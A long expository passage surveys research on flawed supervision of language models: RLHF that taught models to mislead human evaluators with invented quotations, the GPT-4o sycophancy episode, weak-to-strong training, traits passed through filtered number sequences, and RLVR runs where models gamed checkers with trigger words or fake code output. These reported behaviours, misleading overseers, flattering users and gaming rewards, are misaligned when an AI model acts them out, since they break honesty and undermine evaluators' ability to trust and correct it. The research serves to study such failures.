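Wen and colleagues tested the problem on real people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. The researchers trained each model with RLHF and had people judge the answers it gave to 250 questions before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests.

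Two of the reward models learned from human judgments, one from judgments of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot comparisons. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how people's judgments changed with the models' training. False positives are the percentage of wrong answers that people judged correct.

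| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on answers from the trained models as on answers from before training, so carelessness does not explain the result.

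However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious faults in the setup. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. During training, the language model was given a version of the story too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so it could hardly learn to be correct but could still learn to be persuasive.

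Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general comparisons, using the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

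The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-designed RLHF, but it shows what can happen when a reward depends on how an answer sounds and the model has little chance of being right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Flattery from thumbs-up ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers, and note that this has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' ratings. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began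 restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It changed several things at once, including the use of fresher data and of the model's memory of past chats, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The checks before release also missed the flattery. No test measured it, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reaction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the problem was not a shortage of ratings.

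Paid evaluators may also favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of existing comparisons by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

Training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the fact that ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the learned reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. This resembles the choice model, but β now measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

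Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and evaluators prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. The learned reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 5, and 94% with β = 10. A model that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training would change much less.

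Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from making them more common. In this example, the penalty would be 0.41 and the model would still agree 20% of the time, so the method prevents an increase in flattery but does not remove what was already there. Developers also need a way to recognise when an answer agrees with a false belief, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

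### Better help and different questions

Developers can help evaluators notice more, instead of correcting the reward. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot for factual accuracy. The AI system searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of these judgments that agreed.

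| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with people judging its 280 least certain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence it found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI system only 60.5%, which is why combining them worked. Seeing only search results and quotations improved people's judgments, but they relied on the AI system too much when it also showed its verdict and confidence. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. The correct answers in this study came from more careful human raters, so it could not detect mistakes that those raters also made.

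Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a model's answers. In one, some participants also received the model's own advice on how to check its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to give people useful help when they know that a system is usually, but not always, right. Jain and colleagues cite an AI critic that found more faults than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

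Another possible remedy is to ask evaluators a different question. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more comparisons can never remove flattery, because people asked "which answer is better?" can mistake agreement for quality. It favours telling a model what it must not do over asking people which answers they prefer. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the medicine example shows how the approach could help. An evaluator who likes long answers would choose the long one in a comparison despite seeing its mistake, but would report the mistake if asked whether the answer contains one.

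An evaluator who can't see the mistake will get both questions wrong. Wen and colleagues asked people only whether answers were correct. Those judging the stories were paid twice as much for a right judgment as for a wrong one, but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Such evaluators need more time or information, which makes each answer more expensive to judge. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest combining many cheap judgments based on a partial view with some expensive ones based on everything the system did.

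## Models trained on the labels of weaker models

More time and information stop helping once a task is too hard for every available evaluator. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run, however long they study it. Developers would then have to train the model (the student) on labels from a less capable teacher. The student could copy the teacher's errors, but in many experiments it has ended up more accurate than the teacher.

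### Measuring how much a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human teacher. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on these "weak" labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance. The models shared GPT-4's general design, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

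Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student used features from a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own best, a PGR of 42%. A weaker student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, a PGR of 58%, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

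The main experiments used language models on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | An extra confidence term in the loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student | A chain of students of increasing size |
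| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training on the text of the answers first |

In the chess chain, each student labelled new puzzles for the next larger student. On the chatbot task, training on the answers without their ratings raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment would bring the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

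The confidence term rewards the student for keeping to its own predictions. Let w be the teacher's probability that an answer is correct, and let ŝ be the student's own verdict, rounded to 1 or 0. The student then trains towards the blend

(1 − α)w + αŝ.

The weight α starts at zero so that the student first learns from the teacher what the task is. It rises over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, but the student's prediction rounds to "incorrect", or 0. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 20%, so training favours the student's prediction. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding so that half of each batch counted as correct, which kept the student from labelling every answer the same way.

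With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm when the teacher and student were close in size. It is also risky because it strengthens the student's confident mistakes along with its correct answers.

### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested which errors a student copies by changing the pattern of the teacher's errors while keeping its accuracy the same. They used simple classifiers that read a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the teacher used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce all the teacher's errors and was hardly more accurate. When they replaced these errors with the same number of random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips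 to the labels of a teacher that used 300 of the features. The student's accuracy was close to that teacher's accuracy before the flips, so pooling the labels had removed only the random errors.

In an even simpler test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating the teacher's opinion, so the student could fit the labels by repeating it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from around 80% to about 5% with it.

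Errors can also follow a spurious correlation, in which a feature accompanies a label without being a reason for it. In one set of labels, all the errors fell on the longest prompts. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary errors. But a student that gives biased answers may still have learned the right distinction internally. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a large model's internal features. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. They relate this to earlier work on spurious cues, in which training on biased labels produced biased answers but good internal features. A small set of correct labels might therefore be enough to repair such a student.

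The student's pretraining also matters. A large language model already has features that separate, say, favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and a few thousand mostly correct labels are enough to connect those features to the answer. It has no such features for a small model's odd mistakes. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. With longer training, students often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the teacher's mistakes, as networks trained on random label errors do.

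*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model is right on some questions the other gets wrong. Its example is a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on the labels of a teacher with 70% accuracy. Suppose there are 100 questions, and both models are right on the same 45. The student is then right on 15 others and the teacher on 25 others, so at least one of them is right on 85, and a student that combined their knowledge could reach 75. If the teacher were right on all 60 questions the student gets right, at least one of them would be right on only 70.

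### The part of an error that reaches the student

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe exactly which errors a student inherits. They assume that labels are numbers, such as a score for how diseased a plant is, and measure error as the average squared difference from the true score. The student combines fixed features linearly, so it can express only some patterns. In the simplest case, it has unlimited examples and finds, among those patterns, the one closest to the teacher's labels.

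Let f be the true score and e the teacher's error, so the teacher's label is f + e. Split each into a part the student can express and a remainder that is uncorrelated with everything it can express:

f = f₁ + f₂ and e = e₁ + e₂.

The student learns f₁ + e₁, because that is the expressible part of the labels. Its own error is therefore e₁ − f₂. Writing |e₁|² for the average square of e₁, and using the fact that the two kinds of part are uncorrelated, we get

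teacher's squared error = |e₁|² + |e₂|²
student's squared error = |e₁|² + |f₂|².

The student's error includes e₁, the part of the teacher's error that the student can express, but not e₂, the part that it can't. It also includes f₂, the part of the truth that the student can't express. The student therefore beats the teacher only if |e₂|² is larger than |f₂|². If the student can express everything in the teacher's labels, it reproduces them exactly and does no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues saw something close to this when the teacher used the student's own features.

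Suppose a student judges plants from photographs, which show spots and yellow leaves but not the roots or the plant's place in the greenhouse. Each of these four features is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true score is 5 × spots + 1 × roots, so |f₂|², the squared size of the roots term, is 1. Three teachers judge spots and roots correctly but wrongly add something for yellow leaves or the plant's place.

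| Teacher | Weight on yellow leaves | Weight on place | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Teacher A is the most accurate but produces the worst student, which is also less accurate than A. Teacher C's error is 2.5 times A's, but most of it concerns the plant's place, which the student has no access to. Choosing teachers by accuracy, or weighting them by it as is done when combining labellers, can therefore produce a worse student than necessary. Li and Cai prove that the student's error beyond the unavoidable |f₂|² can then be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best weighting.

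Collecting more unlabelled plants doesn't help in choosing a teacher, because each label is the sum of the truth and the teacher's error. Adding a pattern to the truth and subtracting it from the error leaves every label unchanged. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the same teacher and student are consistent with two possible truths. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's under one and 3 lower under the other.

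A few correct labels can settle the matter. If g is the teacher's score and s the student's, the teacher's squared error minus the student's is the average of

g² − s² − 2f(g − s).

The first two terms can be calculated without correct labels, so the only unknown is the average of f(g − s), a single number for each teacher. Simulations with 2 to 256 such comparisons measured how many correct labels were needed to tell which comparisons favoured the student, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. About 100 were enough when all the comparisons depended on the same unknown. When they depended on independent unknowns, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256.

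All of Li and Cai's experiments used artificial data. In one set of constructed teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. The size of this difference for real models is unknown. The theory only approximates full fine-tuning of a neural network, because the network's features change as it learns. The simple sum of squares also needs an extra term for students trained with common forms of regularisation.

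### Learning which labels to trust

Developers can also try to remove a teacher's errors before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is right. Its input is the teacher's internal state at the end of the answer, which can contain signs of an error that do not appear in the answer itself. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to other questions. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

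The table compares this with training on the same number of randomly selected weak labels or correct labels. Qwen3 and OLMo2 are families of open models, and the sizes are in billions of weights.

| Task and models | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
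| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7 → 8 | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. This is a stricter test, because measuring from the teacher's accuracy would give the untrained student in the first row a PGR of 78% before the teacher had taught it anything. On the stricter measure, students trained on random weak labels recover 87% of the possible gain, and those trained on trusted weak labels recover 101%.

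Training on trusted labels did not always work as well as training on correct ones (last row). On general knowledge, trusted labels gave significantly better results than correct labels for one of the eight pairs of models, worse results for two, and indistinguishable results for five.

Fewer errors explain only part of the benefit. Training on the trusted chess puzzles from the third row, but with the official solutions instead of the teacher's moves, gave the student a score of 43.6%, slightly less than with the teacher's moves. Some moves marked wrong were strong alternatives. Most of the advantage over the 39.9% in the last column therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The trust function tended to select easy ones, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so easiness alone does not explain the advantage.

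The selection also helped when each Qwen3 student taught the next larger one. The largest student reached 48.2% on chess, compared with 39.1% without selection.

The method needs correct labels for a related task, and it became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. If those labels share a mistake, the trust function will learn to score answers that repeat it as reliable. With some correct labels for the new task, a developer can at least check the cutoff for keeping weak labels. In one test, a cutoff chosen to keep the error rate below 10% did so, and retained 16% of the weak labels.

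### Traits hidden in correct labels

A teacher can also change a student through labels that contain no errors. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which they told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The share of the copy's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

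Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then had it write number sequences and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control students. A student trained instead on the misaligned model's correct worked solutions to school mathematics problems gave such answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls.

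The effect was strong when teacher and student started from the same weights, and a small example shows why. Suppose raising either of two weights, a and b, makes a model more likely to name owls, and raising a also makes it write the number 574 more often. Training the teacher to name owls more often raises both weights, so 574 becomes more common in its sequences. A student with the same starting weights learns to write 574 more often by raising a, which also makes it more likely to name owls. In a model with different starting weights, the frequency of 574 may depend on weights that don't affect how often it names owls. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if the teacher has taken one small training step from the shared starting point, a small step towards imitating its outputs on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and will almost always move it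 in the same general direction.

Later work found that shared starting weights help greatly but are not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many versions of Pythia, a family of small language models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and among these the median increase in probability was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

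The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it. The effect also depended on the size of the addition and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA does not fully explain the effect.

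Checking labels one by one would not reveal the fault, because any three-digit number is an acceptable continuation of a random-looking sequence. Tang and colleagues showed that much of the signal can lie in how often each number occurs across the dataset. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that kept only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, although students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%.

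A developer could compare the number frequencies with those from an unmodified model and notice a difference, but could not tell from it that the teacher preferred owls. The meaning of the difference depends on how the student's weights connect numbers to animals. Even GPT-4.1 nano showed no added preference for the animal when Cloud and colleagues put the same data in its prompt instead of training it on them. They therefore recommend tracking which models produced the training data. This matters most when a developer trains a new version of a model on outputs from an earlier version with the same starting weights.

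### From weak models to human teachers

Researchers use small models as stand-ins for people because this reproduces the central difficulty, a teacher less capable than its student, while they still have the correct answers to measure what the student learned. They can also repeat the experiment cheaply with many models and tasks. The results extend beyond language models, whose training text may have included answers to similar questions. The student that learned from AlexNet had no earlier training on classification labels, but it still outperformed its teacher.

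The main argument against the analogy is that language models may find human mistakes much easier to imitate than those of a small model, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and their test with the teacher's opinion in the prompt shows that the gains can vanish completely when imitation is easy. Human evaluators also share habits, such as overrating long answers, that a student can easily express. In Li and Cai's terms, such errors belong to the part that reaches the student.

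Their other concern is that people had already solved most of the test tasks, and the training text contained traces of the solutions. The text would contain no such traces of abilities beyond any human's, so those abilities might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment only partly addresses this concern, since people can classify photographs easily. PGR was lowest for predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, which also counts against the analogy.

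Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which schoolchildren aged about eight or nine supervise the strongest models. Another approach is to train only on problems that people can check and hope that the ability carries over to harder ones. On several language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full range of difficulty. But when Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than without training.

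## Automatic checkers that give wrong rewards

For some tasks, developers can use a program as the teacher, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. The program compares a mathematical result with an answer key, or runs a model's code on tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If no simple program can check the answers, another language model can act as the checker.

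Suppose a model writes eight answers and the checker accepts two. GRPO, a common training method, turns each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.7 and the rejected ones −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

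The errors in a fixed training set are there before learning begins, but in RLVR, as in training on human approval, the learner writes the answers that get marked, so its behaviour changes which errors it meets. Suppose a checker accepts every answer containing the word "Certainly", even wrong ones. This causes no errors while the model never uses the word, but if the model uses it in a wrong answer and earns a reward, it will use the word more often and the checker will make more errors. If a checker instead rejects right answers in a particular format, the model tends to drop that format, and the errors become rarer.

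### How random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. When both rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor by which random flips shrink the averages in Kearns's method.

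If a share p of the answers are right, the average reward is a + pJ. Right answers get (1 − p)J more than the average, and wrong ones get pJ less. Random errors therefore multiply the gap between right and wrong answers by J. The table shows three checkers when half the answers are right.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Average reward, right answers | Average reward, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
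| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With the first checker, training makes right answers more common. The second gives no direction, and the third makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) applied this to GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign. Their theory predicts that with any J above zero, the model eventually becomes as accurate as with a perfect checker, but takes longer, about twice as long at J = 0.5. The prediction assumes that the model sometimes finds the right answer, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. It also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often add such a penalty, and the model then settles where the penalty balances the reward signal, so a smaller J also lowers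 the final accuracy.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The table shows the model's accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Its accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
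| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. The runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they can't show whether the models with noisy rewards would have caught up.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, possibly because they gave the rewards a larger standard deviation. With false negatives alone, the checker initially accepts about 4% of the answers, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19. With false positives alone, it accepts about 74%, and the standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing J by the standard deviation gives a signal of 1.6 with false negatives and 0.7 with false positives, although the difference is smaller in groups of eight answers. By the same formula, false positives would do less harm than false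 negatives once most answers were right.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers tend to make the same error whenever an answer has a certain property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so the researchers could add the errors they wanted and still measure the model's true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 further problems.

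| Checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula markup | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
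| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The systematic false negatives in the table also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the markup.

Systematic false positives made training plateau or collapse. When the checker accepted near misses, the models learned to get close to the right answer. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every answer, so in most groups all the answers got the same reward, and accuracy stopped rising.

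When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answer and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output, since nothing ran the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Each reward for "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that rarely gave the right result.

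To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the advantage that a perfect checker would give each answer and averaged it over the answers containing the trigger. They call this average the conditional advantage. It is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same problems. They then trained OLMo separately with each of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

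| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases gave the checker similar error rates at the start, with J around 0.9. If the errors had been random, both runs would have been slightly slower than with a perfect checker. But "to the result" belongs to a sensible way of adding numbers in steps, while rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions and never answer. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rare enough that correct answers displaced it. The initial error rate therefore doesn't show whether the model will use a trigger phrase more often, or what else the model will do when it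 uses one.

A checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it allowed only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

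Models can still learn when false negatives are very common. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. This kind of workaround fails if the checker rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, because no change in wording will earn a reward.

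Not every systematic false positive caused a plateau or collapse. When the word "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word during training, so it never found the error. Rewarding answers of a certain length mostly caused a delay, since length is harder to control than a single word. The main results also held for a model with 32 billion weights, but all the experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial errors.

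### The dispute over noisy rewards

Before this experiment, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how much error RLVR can tolerate. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Its score on MATH-500, a common test, still rose from 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model with extra mathematical pretraining, using only wrong answer keys. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct ones.

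Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some questions, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself had produced as answer keys. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question: six are right, four share the same wrong result and six have other wrong results. If the rewards are flipped, all ten wrong answers get a reward and J is −1. If the key is the shared wrong result, only those four answers get a reward, so the false-positive rate is 40%, the false-negative rate is 100% and J is −0.4.

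The same percentage of errors can therefore have different effects. If half the questions are flipped and the rest are correct, J averages zero, and Lv and colleagues' model failed to learn at that level. If half the keys are wrong as in the example, J averages 0.3, so the model should still improve. Zhu and Kang's models did improve with 50% wrong keys, but on MATH-500 five newer training methods all ended more than 3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. That loss is similar to the 3.8 points Lv and colleagues measured at 40% flips, so the two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest.

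Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes are still worrying, because they reward the model for repeating them. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward during training on these keys than on correct ones. Its accuracy, averaged over five tests, fell steadily as wrong keys became more common, by 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

Another part of the dispute is whether the "wrong" labels were really wrong. Shao and colleagues had found that training only on wrong answers came within five points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the answers labelled wrong and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and some answers were right but formatted differently. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer, compared the labels with these lists and used a second model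 to catch differences in format. This removed 16.4% of the labels. They found no errors in a final hand check of 100 labels.

That discovery undermines Shao and colleagues' result but not that of Lv and colleagues, who deliberately flipped rewards and knew which ones. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers, unlike Lv and colleagues, don't flip rewards at random. To test realistic errors, they corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. People had written the original answers, 372 (62%) of which contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion weights were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

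MATH-500 may also be a poor measure of how much a model learns from rewards. Lv and colleagues trained the same Qwen model without checking its answers, rewarding only phrases such as "First I need to". Its score peaked at 70.2%, close to the 72.0% with noisy rewards, before declining as the answers became too long to finish. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

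*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This may be partly because the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the model on newly generated calculations and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards could also help on other tasks if the model was already good at them, so prior exposure to the test is probably not the whole explanation.

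### Why Qwen and Llama respond differently

Llama models tolerate less noise than Qwen models. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models using wrong answer keys taken from each model's most frequent mistakes. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong keys, but Llama models got worse when at least half were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. In mathematics, Llama's training reward hardly depended on how many keys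 were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising the keys.

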